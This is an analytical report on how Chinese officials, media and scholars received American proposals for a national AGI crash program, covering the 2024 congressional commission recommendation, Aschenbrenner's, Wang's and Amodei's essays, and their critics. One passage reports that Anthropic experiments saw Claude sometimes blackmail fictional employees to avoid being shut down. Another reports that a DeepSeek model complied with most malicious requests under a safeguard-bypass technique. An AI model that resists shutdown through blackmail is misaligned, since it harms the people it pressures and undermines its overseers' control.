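# Chinese readings of American proposals for an AGI Manhattan Project

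## The 2024 proposal to Congress for a Manhattan Project on AGI

In November 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China proposed a crash program, modeled on the one that built the atomic bomb, to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China. The proposal is fewer than 150 words long. Some Chinese commentators took it, along with earlier Silicon Valley essays arguing for a national race, as proof that American warnings about AI risk are a cover for preserving an American lead.

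AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people across all kinds of mental work. There is no agreed test for it. Governments care about it because a country with such systems could run huge numbers of copies as researchers, programmers and planners, and might then pull ahead in science, industry and war at once.

The Manhattan Project, which The Washington Times (2024) called a "crash project" when it reported the proposal, was the secret American effort to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War. The US Army ran it from 1942. It cost about two billion dollars at the time and employed more than a hundred thousand people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Its scientists tested a bomb in New Mexico in July 1945, and American aircraft dropped two on Japan the next month. The United States started the work because it feared a German bomb, but Germany never came close to having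 one and surrendered before the test. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 and China in 1964. American politicians now use the name of this weapons program loosely, for any large and urgent government effort.

### The Commission and what it asked for

The proposal came from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC, or the Commission). Congress created it in October 2000, as part of the legislative branch, to monitor what trade with China means for American national security. The four party leaders in the House and Senate each choose three of its twelve members. In the *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman* (2024), Cleveland thanked Senator Mitch McConnell for her appointment. The members hold hearings (six in 2024, with 59 witnesses), receive briefings, some of them classified, and send Congress a yearly report with recommendations. The Commission cannot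 spend money on a program, issue rules or direct an agency, and Congress is free to ignore its recommendations.

The first recommendation in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* is that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The report defines AGI as systems that are at least as good as people in all cognitive domains and would "surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". To carry out the program, it recommends that Congress give the executive branch "broad multiyear contracting authority" and funding for leading AI, cloud and data center companies to pursue "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". It also recommends that Congress direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating" to items that the AI industry needs.

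Multiyear contracts matter to these companies because Congress normally funds the government a year at a time, while a data center takes longer than that to build and much longer to pay for itself. DX is the higher of two priority ratings that the government can attach to orders under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, including military orders with the lower rating. A DX rating could put an AI project first in line for chips, transformers or generators. The commissioners did not list the items they had in mind or name a budget, a deadline or an agency to run the program. Martina and Tong (2024) noted in the Reuters story *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* that the report gave no specific investment strategies.

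All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report, but it contained 32 recommendations, on subjects from product recalls to export controls (the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China), so some may have approved it without being keen on an AGI program. They also voted to mark ten of the recommendations as particularly important, and the AGI program is listed first among those ten. Cleveland did not mention AGI when she presented the report to the public. The technology measures she highlighted were export controls, import controls, reviews of outbound investment and coordination with partners.

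Several of the other nine priorities are meant to slow China down. One would set up a task force, reporting to the national security advisor, to work on "limiting China's access to and development of advanced technologies" that threaten US security. Another would end China's normal trade status. Readers in Beijing could therefore find the commissioners' wish to keep China behind in the text itself.

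The recommendation does not mention AI safety. It asks for money and priority, but not for testing, safeguards or a plan for a system that fails to do what its makers want. The chapter behind it, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), bases its case for competing in AI on economic growth, military uses and the balance of power. Elsewhere, the USCC report discusses AI as a subject of diplomacy, but skeptically. The commissioners noted that China had agreed in late 2023 to limited cooperation on several subjects, including AI, but had kept working against US policy. They suspected Beijing of offering talks on narrow common interests in order to derail American competition with China, which is nearly the same charge that Chinese critics make against the United States.

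The commissioners asked for a race but issued no safety warning, so their proposal cannot show that such warnings are a cover for racing. Showing that would require a case in which the same people issue the warnings and run the race. The proposal is strong evidence that some advisers to Congress want an American lead, but it is not evidence of why other Americans worry about AI.

### How the commissioners defended it

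Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, was also a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which sells data software to armies and intelligence agencies. He told Reuters that the first countries to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. "China is racing towards AGI", he said, and Americans had to take that extremely seriously. The only practical suggestion Reuters reported from him was to speed up permits for data centers, because energy supply holds back the training of large models.

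Michael Kuiken, who told Axios in February 2025 that he had proposed the idea to his fellow commissioners, made a different case. Everyone seemed to be heading for AGI, he said, and it was critical for the United States to get there first. He described the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program as contracts with industry, and expected an AGI program to work the same way, with the executive branch deciding the details. His description makes the proposal look more like large-scale procurement than like Los Alamos, the government laboratory where scientists designed the bomb.

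The Axios interviewer also asked whether the commissioners had considered that people might lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied, "I'll take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week". He conceded that there were "definitely risks along the way" which the country would have to confront. His reply addressed who should own AGI, but he left the question of whether an owner could control it to later conversations. Asked about regulation, Randall Schriver, then the Commission's vice chair, said that the lack of it did not concern him yet and that complacency while China surged ahead would concern him more.

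By then DeepSeek, a Chinese AI lab, had released models that came close to the best American ones, and Axios asked whether this had made the matter more urgent. Kuiken answered that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, and should not wait for the intelligence agencies to announce that China was ahead. Schriver called the timing of the disclosure "really quite helpful", because the new administration was considering tighter export controls.

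Helberg defended the proposal with a factual claim about China, and anyone can ask for the evidence. Kuiken recommended acting as if the claim were true. This protects against surprise, but it means no finding about China would count as a reason to stop.

### Whether China is racing to AGI

Evidence for Helberg's claim is hard to find in the Commission's report, where it should be. The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for it on the day of the report's release and published his findings in Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the passages that recommend an American race. Lovely said he was not asserting the opposite of Helberg's claim, but argued that if solid evidence existed, the commissioners would have had every reason to print it.

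The USCC chapter contains a good deal about AI in general. China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan in 2017 to lead the world in AI by 2030. The chapter cites estimates that the Chinese state has put more than $150 billion into semiconductors since 2014, and it describes military work on unmanned systems, decision-making and "cognitive warfare". This evidence supports the claim that China wants to lead in AI and wants AI for its armed forces, but none of it concerns a system that outdoes people at everything. The chapter also puts the United States ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and AI models, so the commissioners were proposing a race that, by their own account, the United States was already leading.

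Lovely also tried, with mixed success, to show what Chinese leaders did want. The 2017 plan set a target of 1 trillion yuan for the AI industry by 2030. He put this at about $190 billion, not far above a commercial forecast of $155 billion for the Chinese market in 2030. He took the target as a sign of ordinary industrial growth, whereas some forecasters expect AGI to transform the whole economy. This is a fair reading of the plan, but the plan predates large language models and is weak evidence of what anyone in Beijing wanted in 2024. He also cited a Communist Party document from July 2024, which Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, judged to show concern about AI safety at the top of the leadership.

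He also questions the commissioners' competence. They wrote of "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and called OpenAI a model when it is a company. A more serious flaw is that their definition of AGI conflates a system that is as good as people with one that surpasses the sharpest of them. These are different targets, possibly years apart, and unless the program distinguished between them, no one could tell when it had finished.

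In a reply that Obsolete reprinted, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen relayed what the physicist Steve Hsu had heard from investors, officials and researchers in Shanghai and Beijing. According to Hsu's contacts, China had no Manhattan Project, and people there expected to let the Americans spend the money and then catch up within a few years at lower cost. This account is secondhand and comes from one traveler, although Hsu had long talked up Chinese technology and so had no obvious reason to play it down. Gwern also asked what the United States would do with a lead of a year or two, a question the commissioners never addressed.

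Better evidence came in April 2026, when Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, appeared before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party. In the *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan, Ph.D* (2026), he said that the goal of Chinese policymakers "is not to achieve AGI". They want a general-purpose technology that will speed up manufacturing, health care, research and public services, he said, pointing to the 2017 plan and to "AI Plus", a newer national program for putting AI into use across the economy. He described Chinese firms as competing on cheap and efficient models, wide adoption at home and abroad, and robots and vehicles, though he noted that some, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about reaching AGI.

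The spending Chan cited is consistent with this. Alibaba planned to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while four American companies planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone. But Chan attributed China's course partly to necessity, because export controls and a shortage of capital keep Chinese labs from building at American scale. If chips became plentiful, Beijing's aims could change. Chan was also describing published plans and visible companies, which would not reveal a secret state program.

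Helberg's sentence is therefore accurate about the stated ambitions of a few Chinese companies, but nothing in the Commission's report or in Chan's testimony supports applying it to the Chinese state. Like the Commission, Chan invoked the Manhattan Project, but he used the words "Manhattan Project-like program" to describe China's ongoing effort to build its own semiconductor supply chain. According to Chan, two waves of American controls, under the first Trump administration and then under Biden, turned a slow effort of several decades into an urgent one.

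The Commission's work has since moved toward Chan's picture. In March 2026, the USCC staff paper *Two Loops* repeated the 2024 definition of AGI in a glossary, but its argument was about Chinese open models and industrial data from Chinese factories. *Two Loops* warned that even successful limits on computing power for training might not stop China from building an advantage in the physical economy.

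### What Congress did with it

Two years later, there is no sign that Congress has acted on the proposal. As of August 3, 2026, the law firm Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which deals with intimate images posted without consent. The tracker covers only selected topics, so it could have missed a provision in a larger bill. The closest thing to a national AI project is the Genesis Mission, which the White House started by executive order in November 2025 to use AI and federal data for scientific research.

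At a hearing in June 2026, members of both parties still backed the broader aim of keeping the American lead in AI, according to *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026). But the threat they had in mind had changed. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) released a joint report in which all five findings were about Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. According to the report, American businesses already use these models widely, and the United States has no rival product at the same price and performance.

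The Commission has turned to the same subjects, with Schriver now chair and Kuiken vice chair. None of the ten chapter titles in the USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) mentions AGI; the two chapters on technology deal with data and with China's hold on the "AI stack", from chips to models. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) summarizes the report's 30 recommendations. One is for security assessments of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive uses, and another would require companies that export advanced AI chips to China to certify that the sales do not take capacity that American buyers need. The summary does not mention an AGI program. A Chinese writer who cites the 2024 recommendation in late 2026 is citing advice that Congress did not take and the Commission no longer prioritizes.

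### Who speaks in China, and with what authority

Chinese officials do not treat the Commission as a neutral source. Kuiken led a delegation to China in July 2026, the first such visit in seven years, and complained afterward that many of the meetings he had sought never took place. The news site Guancha (观察者网) recounted this with some relish in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026), which calls the Commission hawkish and quotes Denis Simon, a longtime analyst of Chinese technology, as saying that Beijing sees it as a participant in policy.

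Such an article is better evidence of Beijing's position when it appears in a more authoritative source. The most authoritative sources are speeches by top leaders and documents from the party and the State Council. They seldom discuss particular American proposals. Most of the Chinese reaction comes from less authoritative sources, which rank roughly in this order.

| Speaker | Whose view it is | Weight as evidence of government policy |
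|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry spokespersons | The government's | High, though the answers are short and often formulaic |
| Editorials in state media | The outlet's, under party or state supervision | High for People's Daily and Xinhua; lower for Global Times, which often goes further than officials do |
| State-linked institutes | The researchers', some of whom brief officials | Moderate; useful for what policymakers are hearing |
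| Signed opinion pieces | The author's | Low, unless the author holds office |
| University scholars | Their own | Low to moderate; higher for those who advise ministries |
| Technology media | The editors' and writers' | Very low; better evidence of what engineers and investors read |

The categories overlap. A professor may advise a ministry, work part-time at a state-linked institute and sign a column in China Daily, but the column is still one person's opinion. Under censorship, an article that stays online has official tolerance, which is much weaker than official approval. Technology outlets such as AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心) also depend on traffic and often retell American posts and papers for Chinese readers, so a dramatic headline there may come from an American source. Guancha, a privately run, nationalist commentary site in Shanghai with a large readership, doesn't fit neatly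 into any row. Its hostility to the Commission is its own position, even where officials share it.

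## American essays that tie AI safety to an American lead

The Commission's recommendation contains no safety warning, so Chinese critics who call such warnings a pretext draw instead on essays from the American AI industry. These essays argue that AI could cause a catastrophe and that the United States has to stay ahead in building it, partly because of that danger.

### "Situational Awareness"

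Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the fullest version of the argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay published that June. He had worked at OpenAI on a team that studied how people could control AI smarter than themselves. According to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to set up and secure a national program, people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for AI for years before Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a wider public. The Commission made its proposal five months after the essay appeared.

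Aschenbrenner's argument depends on AI progressing quickly. *Summary of Situational Awareness*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports his prediction that if trends in computing power, spending and algorithms continue, AI will be able to do any remote job by about 2027. Because such AI could also do AI research, superintelligence, meaning systems far beyond human ability, would follow about a year later. If AI arrived slowly, governments would have years for tests and rules, and Aschenbrenner allows that regulation might then be enough. Kannegieter (2024) objected in Lawfare, a national security publication, that the claim of imminence rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Dubach later checked the essay's forecasts in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* and found them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics.

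The chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* then discusses the danger of a rival building superintelligence first. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive technological lead is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. He argues that superintelligence could squeeze decades of weapons research into a few years, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive. It might even let one side find and destroy the other's nuclear submarines. If progress were fast enough, a lead of months could be enough.

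He argued that China could catch up once it tried, not that it was already racing. American companies had made a much bigger bet on AI than Chinese ones, he wrote, but he expected extraordinary efforts from Beijing "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI". In his view, Chinese factories could already make adequate chips, the country had added electricity capacity in a decade about equal to the entire US total, and its spies could steal the algorithms or the finished model from poorly guarded American labs. Kuiken later defended the Commission's proposal with much the same reasoning.

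In *The Project*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI program by 2027 or 2028. In his forecast, the leading labs merge more or less voluntarily, Congress provides trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers move to a secure site. He compares the likely arrangement to the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. He argues that private companies cannot keep out Chinese intelligence, should not command what amounts to a weapon, and would skip safety work under commercial pressure. Although he calls the essay a forecast, he also recommends the program, calling it the only sane option. No such program existed by late 2026.

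The last step in the argument is that a lead gives a developer time to pause for safety. Aschenbrenner expects a moment when researchers cannot tell whether a new system is under control and need to slow down, perhaps for six months. A developer 24 months ahead of its nearest rival could stop for six months to study the problem and still be 18 months ahead. With a lead of only two months, the same pause would leave it four months behind, and it will not stop if it believes that whoever is behind will lose everything.

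The arithmetic is right, but it depends on four assumptions. The first is that the rival keeps to its own pace. A thief with a copy of the model could erase a two-year lead in a day, which is why Aschenbrenner wants the labs secured first. The second is that six months is long enough, and nobody knows how long it takes to make a superhuman system trustworthy. The third is that the measures that widen the lead do not speed up the rival, yet by Chan's account American chip controls turned a slow Chinese effort into an urgent one. The fourth is that the leader will use the time for safety. Aschenbrenner's plan does not require this, and a government with a 24-month lead may well prefer to keep all of it.

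The same calculation would hold if a Chinese developer were ahead. Aschenbrenner therefore needs a political premise to argue for an American lead, and he supplies one at length, citing the Chinese Communist Party's record of mass killing, its camps in Xinjiang, its surveillance and its aims toward Taiwan. He admits that he does not know what the party would do with superintelligence, but he considers the risk too great. A reader in Beijing who rejects this premise will see a plan for American dominance accompanied by a safety argument.

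Aschenbrenner's plan for diplomacy makes that reading easier. He calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful", because a country that cheated could gain a decisive advantage within months. He wants the United States to get ahead instead and "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". Once an American victory is clear, the United States would offer China noninterference and a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. China would therefore join the safety regime after losing the race, on terms set by the United States.

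Safety is a large part of *Situational Awareness*, which has 21 pages on controlling superhuman AI, compared with 15 on China and 15 on the government program, though a separate chapter on security also deals largely with Chinese espionage. The Commission kept the essay's ideas of a race with China and a government program but left out the material on controlling superhuman AI.

*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique on the same forum, disputes that he was only describing what would happen. It treats his essay as securitisation, which means presenting an issue as a threat to national security so that exceptional measures seem justified. On this view, a widely read prediction of a race helps to cause one. This is plausible, but his essay's influence is hard to separate from the other pressures on Washington at the time.

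### Wang's advertisement

On January 21, 2025, the day after Donald Trump's second inauguration, Alexandr Wang ran a full-page ad in The Washington Post telling Trump that "America must win the AI war". Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers and works for the Pentagon. Albergotti (2025), in *Scale AI CEO to Trump*, reported that Wang placed the ad because the new White House was inviting advice from industry.

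The page pointed readers to a letter, Scale AI's *Win the AI War*. It begins with China. Wang wrote that Chinese models had trailed by more than a year in 2023 but no longer did. He then asked the government to do five things: spend more on AI and spend it differently, review regulations that affect the AI workforce, get federal agencies ready for AI by 2027, produce cheap energy, and "ensure safety without stifling innovation". The safety request comes last and takes up about a seventh of the letter. Wang wanted officials to look for gaps in existing rules and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, to develop tests for AI systems.

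Wang did not warn that people might lose control of AI or argue that a lead gives time for safety. His letter hardly contains a safety warning, so it is poor evidence that such warnings are a cover. It is better evidence of a commercial interest in the race, since Scale sold data. Wang complained that Washington put roughly 90% of its AI investment into algorithms, and he held up as an example the leading technology companies, which put 30% into data. At a congressional hearing in April 2025, according to The Japan Times, he asked for a "national AI data reserve", enough power for data centers, and no patchwork of state rules.

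### "The Adolescence of Technology"

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Former OpenAI researchers founded the company because the pace of progress at OpenAI alarmed them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended Amodei's January 2026 essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asks what a national security adviser should fear if a new country suddenly appeared with 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He lists five classes of risk: AI that acts against people on its own initiative, individuals who use it to kill on a large scale, governments or companies that use it to seize power, mass unemployment and concentrated wealth, and unforeseen side effects. As evidence for the first, he cites his own company's experiments,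 including one in which Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were about to shut it down. Models from the other major developers often did the same.

Amodei discusses China mainly in the section on the seizure of power and again near the end of his essay. He ranks the actors who worry him and puts the Chinese Communist Party first because it combines strong AI, an autocratic government and a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies come next, then undemocratic countries with large data centers, then AI companies, including his own. He writes that he has no animus toward China and that the Chinese people are the most likely victims.

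He asks for laws that make AI companies disclose their tests and the problems they find, mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, limits on domestic surveillance, and higher taxes on great wealth. He also wants the United States to stop selling chips, chipmaking tools and data centers to China, and calls this "perhaps the most important single action we can take". He does not ask for a Manhattan Project.

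In his closing pages, Amodei connects the export ban to safety. He considers a general halt impossible because authoritarian countries would carry on, but he argues that if they lack chips for a few years, democracies gain a buffer they can "spend" on building AI more carefully. Soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, he had told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast, that with a two-year lead "maybe we can spend six months" on making systems safe. He explained that a country can stay ahead by speeding up, which leaves less time for care, or by holding its rival back, which leaves more.

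Amodei's version is milder than Aschenbrenner's because it does not need an all-out American sprint, but it is harder to persuade people in China to accept it. The Americans gain time for caution by keeping chips from Chinese companies, so much of the burden of making American AI safer falls on China. Beijing also could not easily check that the Americans were using the time as promised.

Other things Amodei told ChinaTalk count against the idea that his warnings are a pretext. He said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy Anthropic's safety methods. He also conceded that the evidence of danger was nowhere near strong enough to make two competing superpowers pause, and urged safety researchers to find better evidence. Someone using danger only as a pretext would have little reason to play down the evidence for it. Later in 2026 Amodei wrote that transparency laws and export controls "are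 not enough", and he came to support a slowdown.

His company, Anthropic, made the lead an explicit target in *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May that proposes to "lock in a 12-24 month lead" by tightening export controls and stopping Chinese labs from training their models on the outputs of American ones. Anthropic argues that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models without enough testing. It adds that Chinese labs take fewer precautions, noting that only three of 13 leading ones had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025. When the American government tested a common technique for getting around safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures support the narrow claim that the leader's habits matter, but they do not show that Chinese labs would stay careless if they were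 ahead.

By Anthropic's estimate, American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones in mid-2026. If the lead was seven months, a six-month pause would cut it to one month. The argument therefore gave Washington a reason to widen the lead but hardly any room to pause. A Chinese observer would have seen the restrictions without the caution that was supposed to follow.

*Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, lists seven assumptions in the paper that it considers unfounded. One is that only what governments do in the next two years will matter. The newsletter points out that Amodei had published a version of the same two scenarios in January 2025. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to treating China as an existential threat at all and notes that Amodei's long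 essay never mentions the United Nations.

### American arguments against the race

Six weeks after his advertisement, Wang co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper against an AGI Manhattan Project, with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety. Nolan (2025), in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*, reports that their main objection is that rivals would not accept "an enduring imbalance" of power, or the risk that everyone dies, without trying to stop the project. They expect rivals to sabotage any bid for sole control of superintelligence. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither side attacks because both would be destroyed.

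If a 24-month lead is long enough to be decisive, the country behind has every reason not to wait it out. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that the incentives for a first strike would be tremendous. He proposed offering China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. But China would also have the most to gain at that point from attacking American data centers, so the deal would have to be very good, and Beijing would have to believe the offer.

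*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*, an April 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, extends the objection. It argues that if superintelligence is as powerful as advocates of a race believe, a country has to build it without provoking an attack, keep control of it despite the hurry, and then stop the few people in charge of it from taking over their own government. It describes the two countries as being in a trust dilemma, where both prefer that nobody race and each races only if it expects the other to. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each government's choice depends heavily on what it believes about the other, so an official American proposal to race does harm even if Congress ignores it.

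The AI Frontiers commentary disagrees with Aschenbrenner mainly about whether a secret crash program could be detected. He thinks such a program would be too tempting and too easy. The commentary replies that the data centers, the power demand and the movements of researchers would give it away, and that a superintelligence project would look different from ordinary AI work. That last claim is less convincing now that American companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centers for commercial AI, because a satellite image of a data center cannot show what its chips are computing. Verification would need inspectors or monitoring built into the chips, and the commentary proposes both.

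Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, rejects the race. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project*, his response to the Commission on November 20, 2024, he called it "a suicide race" (Tegmark, 2024). He argues that nobody knows how to control a system that is better than people at everything, including AI research, so whoever builds one first loses control first. If he is right, a lead is useless unless the country that holds it stops before building such a system. He also accused the Commission of "scientific fraud" for suggesting that AGI is almost certainly controllable. That accusation is too strong, since the commissioners' recommendation did not discuss control at all.

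All these critics still want a strong United States. Competitiveness is one of the three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*, alongside deterrence and nonproliferation. Tegmark wants the country to build powerful AI tools, short of AGI, that would reinforce American leadership "for generations to come". A person can want this kind of national strength and still be sincere in warning about extinction.

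### Who gains from the race story

Transformer's 2026 article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on research by several writers, is the best collection of evidence on commercial motives. According to the article, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". Palantir and Scale warned about China while pressing for a bigger Pentagon AI budget, and both won large contracts in the same period. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, including to argue for looser copyright rules for training data. Shortly after publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started an investment fund that now reportedly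 manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centers.

Companies have also cited the race with China to fight safety laws. When California considered a bill in 2024 that would have required safety tests for powerful models, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". A group funded by Meta ran advertisements about the race in 2025 and argued against separate state laws. These campaigns used the race to argue for fewer safety rules, whereas the pretext charge is that safety is an excuse for pursuing the lead. They show that companies exploit the race, but they give the charge little support.

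The companies also disagree about what winning requires. Anthropic wants tighter export controls, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling its technology to the world. Each position suits the company's business, but Transformer also accepts that some advocates are sincere. Transformer has a stake too. It discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, has close links with Anthropic and supported research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's chip policy.

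The charge applies most naturally to Anthropic, because it both issues the warnings and asks for the controls. It competes with the Chinese labs that those controls would hold back, and The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that it had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. But Anthropic also backed laws in California and New York that impose disclosure duties on itself, and it kept arguing for tighter chip controls after the Trump administration had turned against them, when silence would have been safer for a government contractor.

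## How Chinese media received the proposal and the essays

Two days after the Commission released its report, China Daily, the Chinese state's main English-language newspaper, attacked it in an editorial, *Call to revoke PNTR status will derail Sino-US trade* (2024). The editorial never mentions AI and is about the recommendation to end China's permanent normal trade relations (PNTR), the status that gives Chinese goods ordinary American tariffs.

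The editorial writers cited an estimate by Oxford Economics, a consultancy, that the tariffs following repeal would cost the United States up to 744,000 jobs by 2025. They also accused the Commission of a "distinctly prejudicial makeup", citing the chair's years with McConnell, the vice chair's work for the Democratic leader Nancy Pelosi, and the views of two other members, Aaron Friedberg and Cliff Sims. They did not name Helberg or Kuiken, the commissioners who spoke in favor of the AGI program. If they had wanted to expose an American plan for AI, they would probably have mentioned Helberg and his job at Palantir.

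A week later, the China Daily news report *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024) did mention the AGI program, but again focused mostly on trade. Of the two experts interviewed, Yang Nan, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, spoke only about PNTR. The comment on AGI came from Anthony Moretti, an American who teaches communication at Robert Morris University in Pennsylvania. He said that Washington treated almost all Chinese technology as a threat, and that "if you consider everything to be a threat", there is no room left for cooperation. He then discussed the data that Chinese products collect, which has little to do with AGI. Xu and Yang explained that the original Manhattan Project produced the atomic bomb, but they drew no lesson from it and did not discuss whether AGI might be dangerous.

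Global Times, a state-run tabloid, devoted an opinion piece to the AI proposal on December 30, 2024, under the headline "US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance". The headline's accusation about motive is fairly mild, since the commissioners had openly stated their goal of American leadership. The headline also does not mention danger or warnings, so it does not go as far as the pretext charge.

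All three pieces appeared in English, so they show what state media wanted foreigners to read about the Commission, which may differ from what people in China read.

### No official reply in November 2024

No Chinese official appears to have responded publicly to the AGI proposal in the days after the report came out on November 19, 2024. Nobody asked about the Commission at Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's press conferences on November 20 and 22, or at Mao Ning's on November 25. The commerce ministry's briefing on November 21 dealt with overseas investment and trade agreements (MOFCOM, 2024).

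The foreign ministry mostly answers the questions it gets, so it was silent partly because foreign reporters did not ask about the proposal. But Chinese state outlets also ask questions at these briefings, often to give the ministry a chance to state its position. Global Times asked questions at two of the three briefings, about American visa restrictions on Hong Kong officials and an election in Uruguay. The ministry may still have commented on the proposal, because the three transcripts do not cover the whole month and the ministry sometimes omits exchanges from the versions it publishes.

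The ministry did comment on related subjects. On November 11, more than a week before the Commission reported, Lin answered a question from Bloomberg about Republican plans to revoke PNTR. He said some American politicians were trying to drag trade relations back to the Cold War, according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams certain US politicians* (2024). On November 25, Mao condemned planned export restrictions as "malicious attempts to block and suppress China".

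The ministry also responds to congressional commissions at times. Global Times' *Chinese FM slams US report which smears 'One Country, Two Systems'* (2024) reported that in December Mao said a different commission, the Congressional-Executive Commission on China, smeared China for political purposes and had no credibility. That commission had criticized Beijing's treatment of Hong Kong and Macao. Tariffs, chips and Hong Kong were ongoing disputes with known stakes, whereas an AGI program was one of 32 recommendations and had no funding, which may fully explain the difference in the ministry's response.

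Lin came close to the pretext charge in December, when he was asked about an American report on China's military. He said the report's purpose was to play up a Chinese threat "only to justify the US desire to maintain military supremacy" (China Daily, 2024). The ministry therefore had the argument ready within weeks of the Commission's report, but Lin used it against claims that China is dangerous, which are much easier to dismiss in Beijing than claims that AI is dangerous.

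The closest thing to a response from the top of the Chinese leadership came in January 2025, when Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang spoke at the World Economic Forum. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), quotes him as warning that if "reckless competition among countries" over AI continued, the world would see a "gray rhino", an obvious and severe danger that people ignore. He offered to work on rules through the United Nations. MIRI is an American group that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence, and it collects such statements because it wants Beijing's support. Ding did not name the Commission or the United States in the passage MIRI quotes, but his listeners could have made the connection, since the Commission had published its recommendation two months earlier. He treated the danger as real,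 not as an American invention, and blamed the race for it.

### Chinese scholars on American AGI plans

Some Chinese-language research from 2025 describes American motives in sharper terms, but it discusses other projects and policies. Li and Yang (2025), in *美国“星际之门项目”对我国AI发展带来的挑战与启示*, studied Stargate, the data center venture that OpenAI and its partners announced at the White House in January 2025. Both work at an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences that advises on science policy, and the science ministry commissioned the project behind their paper. In their abstract, they describe Stargate as a way to speed up AGI and so consolidate America's technological dominance. They present it as a joint effort by government, companies and research institutes. This makes the privately financed venture sound much more like a state program than it was.

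They expect a tighter technology blockade, fiercer competition abroad and a fight over talent, so they recommend that China put more money into research, support its companies and bring experts home. In their abstract, they treat AGI as worth having and do not dispute American safety warnings.

In *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition* (2025), published in a Chinese journal of international affairs, Lu and Cai of Tongji University in Shanghai argue that Washington's aim changed under the second Trump administration from staying ahead to "locking in the gap" (锁死差距). They attribute the change to Chinese models having come so close that a modest lead no longer seemed safe. They see this aim in chip rules, visa restrictions and pressure on allies. The article is careless in places. For example, it dates one Trump procurement rule to February 2024, when Biden was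 president.

Lu and Cai, however, treat American safety policy as more than a disguise. They say the Biden administration used investment and export controls to keep a lead while also building a system for AI safety out of an executive order, rules for federal agencies and technical standards. In their account, the Trump administration dropped much of that system and pushed harder to keep the lead. They quote Vice President JD Vance's remark in Paris in February 2025 that worrying about safety would not win the AI future. If American officials talked less about safety as they became more intent on dominance, as Lu and Cai describe, that is hard to reconcile with the view that the talk served dominance. Lu and Cai still see considerable room for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety.

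### Duff's count of Chinese articles

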